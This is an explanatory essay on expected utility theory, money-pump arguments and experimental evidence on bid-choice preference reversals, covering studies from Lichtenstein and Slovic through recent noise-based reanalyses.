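# Are humans rational? Preference reversals, bounded rationality and the modelling of human values

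## Expected utility and what it asks of a chooser

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In its simplest form, a chooser gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, when they showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if following this rule. Economists have used the theory to predict what people do, and philosophers have used it to work out what people ought to do.

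People do not always choose as expected utility theory predicts. For instance, they sometimes choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Whether such findings show that people are irrational depends on what the theory requires and why anyone should comply with it.

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. Most philosophers treat preferences as judgements that explain people's choices. Revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, identifies preferences with the choices themselves, or with dispositions to make them.

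A lottery, also called a gamble or a bet, is a list of possible outcomes, each with its probability. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery with one entry.

Utility is a number that represents how desirable something is to a particular person. If we know only that she prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, any three numbers in that order will do. Her preferences between lotteries narrow the choice of numbers. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have a utility of 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed. Because each person's scale has its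 own arbitrary zero and unit, we cannot tell from the numbers whether Cardiff means more to her than to her neighbour.

The expected utility of a lottery L, with outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on at probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is then

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

### The four axioms and the theorem

Why add and multiply, though? Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume the formula. They started from conditions on preference and derived it.

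*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who can neither rank an apple and an orange nor call them equally good violates it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses a small improvement to distinguish this from indifference. If a penny is added to the apple, an indifferent person will now take the apple, while a person who cannot compare the two fruits may still have no preference. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, since they see nothing irrational in having no view. This doubt does not arise on the revealed preference reading, because a person who has to choose will choose something.

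*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and likewise for "at least as good as". Gustafsson's example of a violation is a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. When she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one.

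*Continuity* requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. However bad A is, a small enough chance of it is worth taking to get C instead of B. Many people would say they wouldn't accept any risk of death for $10. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death.

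Under *independence*, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. If A is at least as good as B, then a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million because she does not want to risk getting nothing. Offered a two-in-three chance of $1 million or a one-in-three chance of $3 million, she chooses the second, because she might get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Her choices violate independence, because the second pair is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing (two thirds of an even chance is one in three). The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problems of this type in the 1950s, and many people whose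 answers violate independence see nothing wrong with them on reflection.

By the theorem, a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

A person who satisfies the axioms counts as maximising expected utility, whatever she wants and even if she has never done a calculation, because some set of numbers fits her preferences. If her preferences break even one axiom, no utility function fits them. An experimenter can therefore detect a violation without knowing anything about her tastes.

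### Two bets, worked through

Take a person whose utility for money is the square root of the amount in dollars. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before: $16 is four times as much money as $4 but only twice the utility. Offer her two bets:

- a 0.97 chance of $4, otherwise nothing. Researchers call a bet of this kind a P-bet, because it has the higher probability of winning.
- a 0.31 chance of $16, otherwise nothing. This is a $-bet, because it has the larger prize.

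The P-bet scores 0.97 × √4 = 1.94. The $-bet scores 0.31 × √16 = 1.24. She should choose the P-bet.

The cash equivalent of a bet is the sum whose utility equals the bet's expected utility. Here it is the square of the score, which is about $3.76 for the P-bet and $1.54 for the $-bet, so she should put the higher price on the bet she chose.

A different person might value every dollar equally, so that utility equals the amount of money. For him the P-bet has an expected utility of 3.88 and the $-bet 4.96, so he should choose the $-bet and also price it higher. Expected utility theory allows both his preferences and the first person's. It rules out choosing the P-bet while pricing the $-bet higher, whatever the person's attitude to risk, as long as they prefer more money to less. If the P-bet has the higher expected utility, the sum of money equal in value to it must also be larger.

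### Two assumptions outside the axioms

That last step relied on an assumption that the four axioms do not contain. The axioms concern a preference relation, but experimenters observe only choices, prices and ratings. *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) describes preference in the axiomatic theories as a primitive notion, which researchers interpret through procedures such as choice or pricing. To treat choices and prices as evidence about one set of preferences, researchers have to assume procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order.

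Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, goes as far as making this the distinguishing feature of any theory of rational choice, and notes that economists had long assumed it as a matter of course. His reconstruction shows how much work it does. Suppose a person owns each bet in turn and names the lowest price at which she would sell. The experimenter then makes a random offer. If the offer reaches her price she sells at the offer; if it falls short she keeps the bet and plays it. She gains nothing by exaggerating, since her price has no influence on the offer. Say she names $5 for the $-bet and $3 for the P-bet. Then:

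1. She would rather play the $-bet than accept $4.99.
2. She would rather have $4.99 than $3.
3. She finds $3 at least as good as the P-bet.
4. By transitivity, she prefers the $-bet to the P-bet.

If she nonetheless takes the P-bet when choosing directly, something in the chain has failed. Perhaps her preferences are not transitive. Perhaps she does not always prefer more money to less, which is hard to believe. Or perhaps pricing and choosing do not draw on one order at all. Her answers alone cannot settle which. (A person may of course care about the procedure itself, say because she dislikes haggling. Braga's treatment is to count that among the consequences she is evaluating.)

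The psychologist Paul Slovic drew a more radical lesson. In *The construction of preference* (1995), he asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different preference orders.

The other hidden assumption is that a person's preference between A and B should not depend on whether C is also available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It differs from the independence axiom, which is about the components of a lottery. The preference relation in the theorem compares two options and does not depend on the rest of the menu, so anyone who combines choices from several menus into one ranking is making this assumption.

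Preferences can seem to violate transitivity when one description covers two different outcomes. Gustafsson discusses a person who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. She explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. "Staying at home" therefore names two different outcomes, and her three choices are consistent once we describe them separately. The philosopher John Broome argues more generally that if the context changes how a person perceives an option, the option's description should include that change, and otherwise its desirability should stay the same.

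Larry Temkin, another philosopher, disputes this. He argues that different features can matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare the first and second of three cars on speed, the second and third on safety, and the first and third on beauty. Temkin sees no reason to expect those three verdicts to form a consistent ranking.

Broome's move also makes it possible to explain away any violation of any axiom, given enough freedom to redescribe outcomes. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. A rational person may care about whether a choice is cowardly, but not about the bare fact that another option was available. This limit seems sensible, but it means that somebody has to judge what it is reasonable to care about before using the axioms to show that anyone is inconsistent.

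### The money pump

The classic reason for a person to give up cyclic preferences is that someone could exploit them to take her money. Gustafsson illustrates this with a new professor in 1955 and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title makes up for the slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because the salary difference between those two is large.

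He starts with A. The dean offers him C in exchange for A and $20, and he accepts. He then pays another $20 to trade C for B, and another $20 to trade B for A. He now has the contract he started with and has lost $60, and the dean can repeat the trades.

An obvious objection is that the professor can foresee this. Suppose he knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last. If he ever holds B, he will pay to get back to A. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave him with A after paying $60, while refusing it would leave him with C after paying only $20. He prefers the latter, so he will refuse. Knowing that, he makes the first trade and stops. Nobody has exploited him, because he has paid $20 for a contract he likes better than the one he had.

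Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with an exploiter who repeats offers that the victim turns down. Foresight does not stop this pump. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, came to think that the argument assumed too much, because it requires the victim to trust that he will choose rationally in future even at points he could only have reached by acting irrationally.

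Gustafsson's preferred version avoids this by putting the payment first. Adapted to the professor's case, it begins with the dean offering to take $20 and end the meeting, leaving the professor with A. If the professor declines, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge. If he declines again, the dean will make a final offer to swap A for C at no charge. The professor would accept that last offer, since he prefers C to A. At the second offer he is therefore in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer he is in effect choosing between A less $20 and B, so he pays as long as he prefers A to B by more than $20. He could have kept A for nothing by declining all three offers. Every choice this reasoning recommends ends the series of offers, so the professor only has to trust his own rationality at points he can reach without having already chosen irrationally.

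The professor could avoid the pump by refusing all three offers. A resolute chooser, who makes a plan and sticks to it, would do so, and Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit such a person. But he replies that rationality governs actions one at a time and does not require resoluteness. On this view, when the third offer arrives, the professor can have C, which he prefers to A, and his earlier plan gives him no reason to refuse. Gustafsson likewise assumes that only the options still available should count. Anyone who wants to keep cyclic preferences and escape the pump should reject this assumption, which is much more contestable than the story about the dean makes it look.

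Gustafsson builds further money pumps against violations of completeness and independence, each with extra premises, and concedes that for continuity he has only something close to one. His point is that rationality should not depend on the luck of never meeting such a dean, not that cyclic preferences are likely to cost anyone money.

### Describing, prescribing and succeeding

Whether people actually have cyclic preferences is a separate question, which experiments can answer without any view on how people ought to choose. The psychologist Luce (1990), for example, went through the four principles behind a close relative of expected utility theory, picked out those he was convinced are descriptively inaccurate, and concluded that a descriptive theory must abandon them. That doesn't settle whether people should follow them, just as frequent mistakes in long division are no evidence against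 the rules of division. But when people break an axiom, hear the case for it and calmly stand by their answer, that is at least some evidence against the axiom as a standard.

Even if the axioms are a good standard of coherence, it is not obvious that coherence is the right test of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between having consistent preferences and preferring the means to one's ends, both of which expected utility theory appears to prescribe. The representation theorems make these look like a single demand, but there are many ways of being consistent, and perhaps not all of them serve a person's ends. A man who wants above all to catch his train, but always ranks slower routes to the station above faster ones, has transitive preferences over routes and misses trains because of them. Someone else may follow a rough rule of thumb that occasionally gives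 her cyclic preferences, and still mostly get where she wants to go.

Dunwoody's *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (2009) reports the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's argument that researchers' verdicts on human competence depend on whether they test for coherence or for correspondence, which means accuracy about the world. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) argues against coherence as the test. It finds little evidence that violations of coherence are harmful, or that people would fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones, and adds that well-adapted rules of behaviour can imply incoherence.

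This weakens the inference from "this person's choices form a cycle" to "this person is choosing badly", because the money pump is not evidence of actual harm and Arkes and colleagues find little such evidence elsewhere. It does not refute Gustafsson, who never claimed that violations are harmful in practice. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* contrasts the axiomatic approach, which evaluates the coherence of behaviour, with its rival, which evaluates the processes behind the behaviour by how well they can be expected to perform. A person can therefore choose incoherently while using a process that can be expected to perform well.

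## Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1968 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people attend to different things when they choose a gamble and when they price one. Choices depended mainly on the probabilities, and prices mainly on the amounts of money. They reasoned that the right pair of bets should lead people to choose one and put the higher price on the other, which expected utility theory rules out. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tried this with pairs such as:

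- a 0.99 chance of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1 (the P-bet)
- a 0.33 chance of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $2 (the $-bet)

The two bets have almost identical expected values, $3.95 and $3.94. A person who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher makes a bid-choice reversal. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, violates the theory equally, but Lichtenstein and Slovic did not expect to see it often.

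### Imaginary bets

In Experiment I, which involved no actual gambling, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

The students chose the P-bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet, while 144 never made the opposite reversal. Indifference between the bets does not explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the students' average strength of preference for the P-bet was 3.10 when they went on to reverse and 3.06 when they did not. The odd prices were mostly those of the $-bets, which averaged $3.56 above expected value, while P-bet prices averaged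 7 cents below it.

In Experiment II, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students for buying prices instead, the most they would pay to play each bet. They tested 74 students on 49 pairs of bets and reported results for 66 of the students. The students no longer priced the $-bets above expected value. After choosing the P-bet, they priced the $-bet higher about 51% of the time, compared with 83% in Experiment I. They also priced the P-bet higher after 27% of their $-bet choices, up from 6%. Still, 46 of the 66 students reversed more often after choosing the P-bet than after choosing the $-bet.

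Expected utility theory allows some reversals only in the buying version. Someone who pays $3 for a bet and wins $16 is only $13 better off, so she weighs different outcomes when buying than when choosing. A seller weighs the same outcomes in both tasks, yet sellers reversed more often.

With 49 pairs, Lichtenstein and Slovic could also see which features of the bets were related to students' choices and bids. Students chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did. Which bet had the larger possible loss had no effect on their bids. The ratio between the two prizes affected their bids but had almost no correlation with their choices.

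### Real money and honest prices

People who imagine selling something have no particular reason to name an honest price. For Experiment III, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore used a mechanism that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, now called BDM. It is the random-offer procedure from Braga's reconstruction, in which a participant sells the bet for the amount offered if that is at least her price, and otherwise plays the bet.

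Suppose the bet is worth $4 to her. If she asks for $6 and the offer is $5, she misses a sale she would have liked. If she asks for $3 and the offer is $3.50, she sells a bet she would rather have played. Asking for $4 avoids both mistakes, so she cannot do better than to ask for what the bet is worth to her.

She loses little if her price is slightly off, though. If every offer between $0 and $10 is equally likely and she asks for $5 when the bet is worth $4 to her, the offer has a one-in-ten chance of falling between the two. When it does, she loses 50 cents on average, so her expected loss is 5 cents. The argument for honesty also relies on the independence axiom, and Braga notes that apparently no one noticed this for over a decade.

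Lichtenstein and Slovic ran Experiment III with only 14 participants, testing each one alone. Each participant made every choice and set every price three times, and heard his earlier answers before giving the final one. A roulette wheel settled the bets. The participants played for points, which the experimenter converted into between 80 cents and $8 at the end. They priced the $-bet higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the P-bet, and priced the P-bet higher in 11% of the cases where they had chosen the $-bet. Six participants priced the $-bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet, and another five did so sometimes.

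Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the game to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972; published in a journal in 1973). A professional dealer ran it, and players staked their own money, starting with 250 chips. Players could value each chip at up to $5, but nobody chose more than 25 cents. Forty-four people completed 53 games. Seven were dealers, and the others included a mathematician and a sheep rancher. The largest win was $83.50 and the largest loss $82.75.

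When the bets were favourable, the players chose the P-bet 229 times and priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They made the opposite reversal after 25 of their 255 $-bet choices (10%).

Half the bets in the casino were unfavourable. In these the $-bet carried a small chance of a large loss, and players could offer to pay the dealer to avoid playing. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted that players would mirror the usual pattern, choosing the $-bet over the P-bet but then offering more to avoid it. This happened in 85 of the 112 cases where players had chosen the $-bet (76%). The result is useful because some people might set high prices to keep a bet and enjoy playing it, and with losing bets that habit would work against the predicted reversal.

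But the 76% probably overstates the support for the prediction. Lichtenstein and Slovic left out 182 of the 530 answers on unfavourable pairs, mostly because the two prices had different signs. In 134 of these, the player put a positive price on the $-bet and a negative one on the P-bet, the reverse of the predicted order. The evidence from favourable bets is much cleaner.

### Economists try to discredit the finding

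David Grether and Charles Plott published the first response from economists in 1979, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. In their own words, they designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They had a long list of other things that might have gone wrong:

- Most of the earlier bets were imaginary, and the participants in Experiment III didn't learn what their points were worth until the end.
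- Careful decisions take effort, and without enough money at stake people may fall back on crude rules.
- People who play bets along the way become richer or poorer, which could change their attitude to risk between one task and the next.
- Being asked for a selling price might trigger a habit of bargaining, even when the buyer's offer is random.
- The participants might have been confused, or suspicious. The experimenters were psychologists, who have a reputation for deceiving their subjects.

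Grether and Plott used the 1971 bets. They paid one group a flat $7 and let the other play for real money, using BDM to elicit prices. To stop winnings from building up during the session, they drew one decision at random at the end and played only that one, a practice that later became widespread.

Incentives did not eliminate the reversals. Participants priced the $-bet higher after 71 of their 127 P-bet choices (56%) without incentives and after 69 of 99 (70%) with them. They made the opposite reversal after only 11% and 13% of their $-bet choices, respectively. To test the bargaining explanation, Grether and Plott ran a second experiment that avoided the language of selling and asked for the exact amount that would leave the participant indifferent between the money and the bet. The reversal rates hardly changed. Grether and Plott had hoped to rule out a violation of procedure invariance,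 but they accepted that there was one.

Others were still sceptical. Braga describes how Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) multiplied the stakes by 100 in play money, then divided 2,000 real Swiss francs among 84 participants according to their play winnings. These participants reversed 45% of their P-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Reilly (1982) suspected that participants did not believe in the money, so he put $4 on each person's desk at the start. Reversals seem to have become less frequent, but he had also changed other things. Telling people the expected value of each bet also produced a statistically significant reduction, but the rate remained quite high.

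### Did incentives make it worse?

Grether and Plott were surprised to find the effect "even stronger" with real money, and the finding became famous. Whether the effect was stronger depends on the denominator. As a share of all choices, bid-choice reversals fell slightly with incentives, from 71 of 264 (about 27%) to 69 of 276 (25%). They rose as a share of P-bet choices because people chose the P-bet less often, 36% of the time with incentives compared with 48% without them.

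| Experiment | P-bet choices reversed | $-bet choices reversed | Bid-choice reversals as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, imaginary, selling prices | 83% | 6% | 42.5% |
| Experiment II, imaginary, buying prices | 51% | 27% | 27.1% |
| Experiment III, real play, selling prices | 56% | 11% | 32.1% |
| Las Vegas, favourable bets | 81% | 10% | 38.2% |
| Grether and Plott, flat fee | 56% | 11% | 26.9% |
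| Grether and Plott, real money | 70% | 13% | 25.0% |

Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, argues that the share of P-bet choices that are reversed is a poor measure. Suppose people choose the P-bet 10% of the time and, independently, price it higher 10% of the time. They will then reverse 90% of their P-bet choices and only 10% of their $-bet choices, which looks like a dramatic effect. Yet the two kinds of reversal are equally common, each making up 9% of all choices.

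Braga prefers to compare the two kinds of reversal as shares of all choices. On that measure, the gap between them narrowed from about 22 percentage points to about 17 when Grether and Plott introduced incentives. He also fitted a model in which people obey expected utility theory but draw their tastes at random for each decision, and found it slightly harder to reject for the group with incentives. He concludes only that there is no evidence that incentives strengthened the effect. That seems right, but the numbers also give little reason to expect that real money would remove it.

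### Repetition, arbitrage and markets

In most of these experiments, people priced each bet once and learned nothing from the result. Practice, or losing money through inconsistency, might reduce these reversals.

After Experiment III, Lichtenstein and Slovic informally interviewed 11 of the 14 participants, explained the inconsistency and pressed them to resolve it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only when the experimenter described a money pump, in which he would sell them the $-bet at their own price, swap it for the P-bet they preferred, and buy that back for less. Two refused to change anything. Another student, asked about the two ways he had judged the bets, said that "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough. I wouldn't change them."

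Chu and Chu (1990) carried out trades of this kind, so that reversals cost their participants money. Most of the reversals disappeared within a few rounds. This suggests that people can learn to avoid the inconsistency when someone exploits it directly and repeatedly, but most people get much weaker correction for their everyday inconsistencies.

Practice alone has had mixed results. The psychologist Harold Lindman reported in 1971 that people's prices had become more consistent with their choices by the sixth time through the task. Pommerehne and his colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the same participants and found a reduction in reversals that was too small to be statistically significant.

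Cox and Grether (1996) combined repetition with a market by having participants bid against one another instead of against a random offer. After five rounds of a second-price auction, bids were generally consistent with choices, and the usual kind of reversal was no more common than the opposite kind.

Whether practice in a market removes the asymmetry between the two kinds of reversal seems to depend on the type of auction. Braga analyses an experiment that he ran with Chris Starmer in 2001, in which participants auctioned each bet five times in a row and then chose between the bets. In one group the second-ranked bid set the price, and the asymmetry was gone in the final bids, which gave 16 bid-choice reversals and 15 opposite ones out of 87 responses. In the other group the second-to-last bid set the price, and the asymmetry largely remained, with 30 bid-choice reversals and 7 opposite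 ones out of 86.

This counts against the view that markets help people discover what they really want, since both groups should then have ended up with prices that matched their choices. People may instead move their next bid towards the market price they see, whatever the bet is worth to them. In a selling auction where a low bid sets the price, this would lower the inflated prices of $-bets and make reversals rarer, even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences. The five-round results cannot rule out this explanation.

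### Replications and the problem of noise

Recent experiments still find the effect. Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023), in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference*, reproduced it with 86 participants who had real incentives, and found that people who correctly remembered their earlier choices reversed less. In an experiment from *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants made 16 direct choices and also valued the options one by one. They mostly chose the low-risk lotteries but on average put higher values on the high-risk ones. Similarly, with delayed payments, people tended to choose the option with the shorter wait but put a higher value on the one with the longer wait.

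The harder problem is how much of this is noise. People misread bets and change their minds, so some reversals will occur by accident. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether accidents could explain all of them. In their model, a participant truly prefers the P-bet with probability p, makes the wrong choice with probability r, and ranks the two prices wrongly with probability s. There are two routes to a bid-choice reversal. He may prefer the P-bet, choose correctly and misprice, or he may prefer the $-bet, choose wrongly and price correctly:

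Pr(bid-choice reversal) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

By the same reasoning,

Pr(opposite reversal) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s

If p is one half, the model predicts that the two kinds of reversal will be equally common however often people slip, but in Experiment I their rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. Other values of p don't fit either. Solving the model from the observed answers gives a value for p(1 − p) above 0.25 in all three experiments, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25 for any probability p.

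Braga points out a gap in this argument. The model assumes that people misrank the prices equally often whichever bet they prefer. Suppose instead that a distracted person names a random amount between zero and the prize. For a pair with prizes of £8 and £32, the $-bet will then get the higher price seven times out of eight, because its prices can go higher. Careless pricing could therefore produce many more bid-choice reversals than opposite ones. Carelessness does not very plausibly explain Experiment III, where participants had careful instructions and a chance to revise each price twice, but it may well have contributed to the results from imaginary bets.

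In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) collected 323 earlier experiments, nearly all from a recent meta-analysis by Lu. In 72% of them, the share of people choosing the safer option was larger than the share whose valuations favoured it. They argue that people with stable preferences could still produce this gap, because choosing and pricing may be noisy to different degrees. Someone who mildly prefers the P-bet might choose it 80% of the time and price it higher only 55% of the time. Her preference counts as stable as long as both percentages are on the same side of 50%. The same rule applies to a group if tastes and errors are symmetric and independent of each other. By this standard, 45% of the experiments looked inconsistent with stable preferences, and only 20% by more than sampling error could explain.

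This very forgiving test uses only the overall percentages for choices and prices, and ignores who gave which answers. Experiment I, taken as a whole, would pass it. The students chose the P-bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time, and 51% is too close to half to be sure that the two figures are on different sides of it. Yet most of those students reversed every time they had the chance.

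O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge the low power and analyse 424 experiments that recorded choices and valuations from the same people. Assuming that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they reject stable preferences in roughly 80% of the 84 groups of experiments. However, the deviations have no consistent direction. People tended to be more cautious in choosing than in valuing when they compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, but more cautious in valuing when the lottery had three outcomes.

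This is good evidence that choices and valuations can differ by more than noise, and a reason to doubt that choosing always makes people more cautious. It is weaker evidence about the original effect, because people in these 424 experiments gave an amount that would make two options equally good, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants put a separate cash price on each bet. A large prize can more easily inflate a cash price than sway a direct comparison, so the usual direction might well remain if P-bets and $-bets were analysed in the same way.

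## Which assumption the bid-choice reversal breaks

Braga's reconstruction showed that anyone with transitive preferences who honestly prices the $-bet higher must also prefer it to the P-bet. So if someone prices the $-bet higher but chooses the P-bet, either her preferences are cyclic or at least one of her prices differs from what the bet is worth to her when she chooses. The price may differ because she uses different rankings for choosing and pricing, in which case procedure invariance fails. Or she may have a single ranking, but the payment rule gives her a reason to state a price other than the bet's value to her.

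### Honest prices and the independence axiom

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that under BDM, the random-offer procedure, stating your true minimum selling price is the best strategy only if your preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Suppose a participant holds the $-bet, and the offer is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. She must decide in advance whether to accept $4. Her decision matters only if that offer comes up, so she is comparing a one-in-ten chance of $4 with a one-in-ten chance of playing the bet, with everything else the same. Independence requires her to rank these two chances as she would rank $4 and the bet in a direct choice.

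Someone who is drawn to certainty may not state the lowest sure amount she would accept for a bet. She might take a sure $4 over the $-bet, yet prefer a one-in-ten chance of the bet to a one-in-ten chance of $4, since neither is certain. She will then ask more than $4 for the bet, even though she would accept a sure $4 for it. Her price for the P-bet has less room to rise, because it would be silly to ask for more than its small prize. She could therefore make a bid-choice reversal even though her preferences are transitive and do not depend on the task.

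Charles Holt had raised a related problem in 1986 with paying people for one decision drawn at random. The draw turns the whole session into one large lottery, and a person who violates independence may not make each decision as if it were the only one.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) avoided the problem with BDM with what they called an ordinal payoff scheme. At the end of a session with real payoffs, they drew a pair of bets at random. The participant then had an even chance of playing the bet he had chosen from that pair or the bet he had priced higher. Nobody bought or sold anything, so only the order of the two prices mattered.

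Someone who reverses under this scheme has an even chance of playing either bet. A person who violates independence might prefer that mixture to either bet alone. But the opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet and pricing the P-bet higher, would give her the same mixture, so a taste for mixing cannot explain why people reverse mainly in one direction, as they still did under this scheme. Tversky and colleagues also found reversals with delayed payments, which involve no lottery, so the independence axiom does not apply to them. A misleading payment rule may have inflated some of the earlier results, but it does not explain the effect well.

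### Regret and cyclic preferences

If preferences really are cyclic, the prices people state can be their true valuations. Regret theory, proposed in 1982 by David Bell and, separately, by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, allows cyclic preferences. It assumes that a person compares what she gets with what she would have got from the option she turned down, and that large differences matter disproportionately more than small ones.

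For example, suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and she cubes each difference in utility before multiplying it by its probability. Her options are the two earlier bets (a 0.97 chance of $4 and a 0.31 chance of $16) and a third option of $2.56 for certain, which has a utility of 1.6.

- **The $-bet against $2.56.** The bet leaves her 2.4 ahead with probability 0.31 and 1.6 behind with probability 0.69. The scores are 0.31 × 2.4³ = 4.29 for the bet and 0.69 × 1.6³ = 2.83 for the money, so she takes the bet.
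- **$2.56 against the P-bet.** The bet leaves her only 0.4 ahead with probability 0.97, which scores 0.06. It leaves her 1.6 behind with probability 0.03, which scores 0.12 for the money, so she takes the money.
- **The P-bet against the $-bet.** If the bets are independent, the P-bet leaves her 2 ahead with probability 0.67, a score of 5.35. The $-bet leaves her 2 ahead with probability 0.30 and 4 ahead with probability 0.01, a total of 3.00. She takes the P-bet.

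She honestly prices the $-bet at about $3.01 and the P-bet at about $2.32, so she will make a bid-choice reversal without being mistaken about what she prefers.

Regret theory does rule out what researchers call a strong reversal, in which she chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet above the P-bet's $4 prize. If she prices the $-bet above $4, she would rather have it than a sure $4. According to the theory, she must then also prefer it to the P-bet, which never pays more than $4.

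### A sure sum between the two prices

Tversky and colleagues tested for cycles by adding a sure sum X to each pair of bets. Participants chose between the two bets and between each bet and X, and they priced both bets. The useful cases are bid-choice reversals in which X falls between the two prices. Suppose a participant chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6, and X is $3.80. If her prices agree with her choices between each bet and X, she should take the $-bet over $3.80 and $3.80 over the P-bet, which would complete a cycle. Any other answers mean that at least one price disagrees with those choices.

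| $-bet or X? | P-bet or X? | Diagnosis | Share of 620 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | X | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| X | X | $-bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| X | P-bet | $-bet overpriced and P-bet underpriced | 18.4% |

By this test, nine in ten reversals involved a price inconsistent with the person's choices, and the $-bet was overpriced in 84% of them. "Overpriced" means only that the price is higher than her choices imply. Her choices might equally be too cautious, and the test does not show whether her price or her choices serve her better.

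Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, raise two objections to the test. The first is that participants had no reason to get the amounts right, because only the order of the prices affected the payoff. A person who wanted to play the $-bet could price the bets at $6 and $3 or at $16 and $4 and would play it either way. But the diagnosis depends on the amounts, because it compares each price with X.

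They also point out that an experiment with a few preset sums can miss cycles. The person in the regret example has cyclic preferences only for sums between $2.32 and $3.01. If she also exaggerated the price of the $-bet, an X of $3.80 would fall between her prices, and she would prefer it to both bets. The test would correctly record overpricing but miss the cycle, so the 10% figure may be too low.

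It may also be too high, because people do not always give the same answer twice. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who choose each of two bets half the time when the bets are paired directly. They also choose each bet half the time when it is paired with a particular sum of money, which is the same for both bets. Offered a somewhat larger sum, they still take the $-bet 27% of the time but the P-bet only 7%, because their choices about the $-bet are more variable. The chance of the cycle that matches the usual reversal is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or about 2.6%. If an experimenter asked each person each question once, a standard significance test would be expected to indicate a systematic violation of transitivity, although nobody has cyclic preferences.

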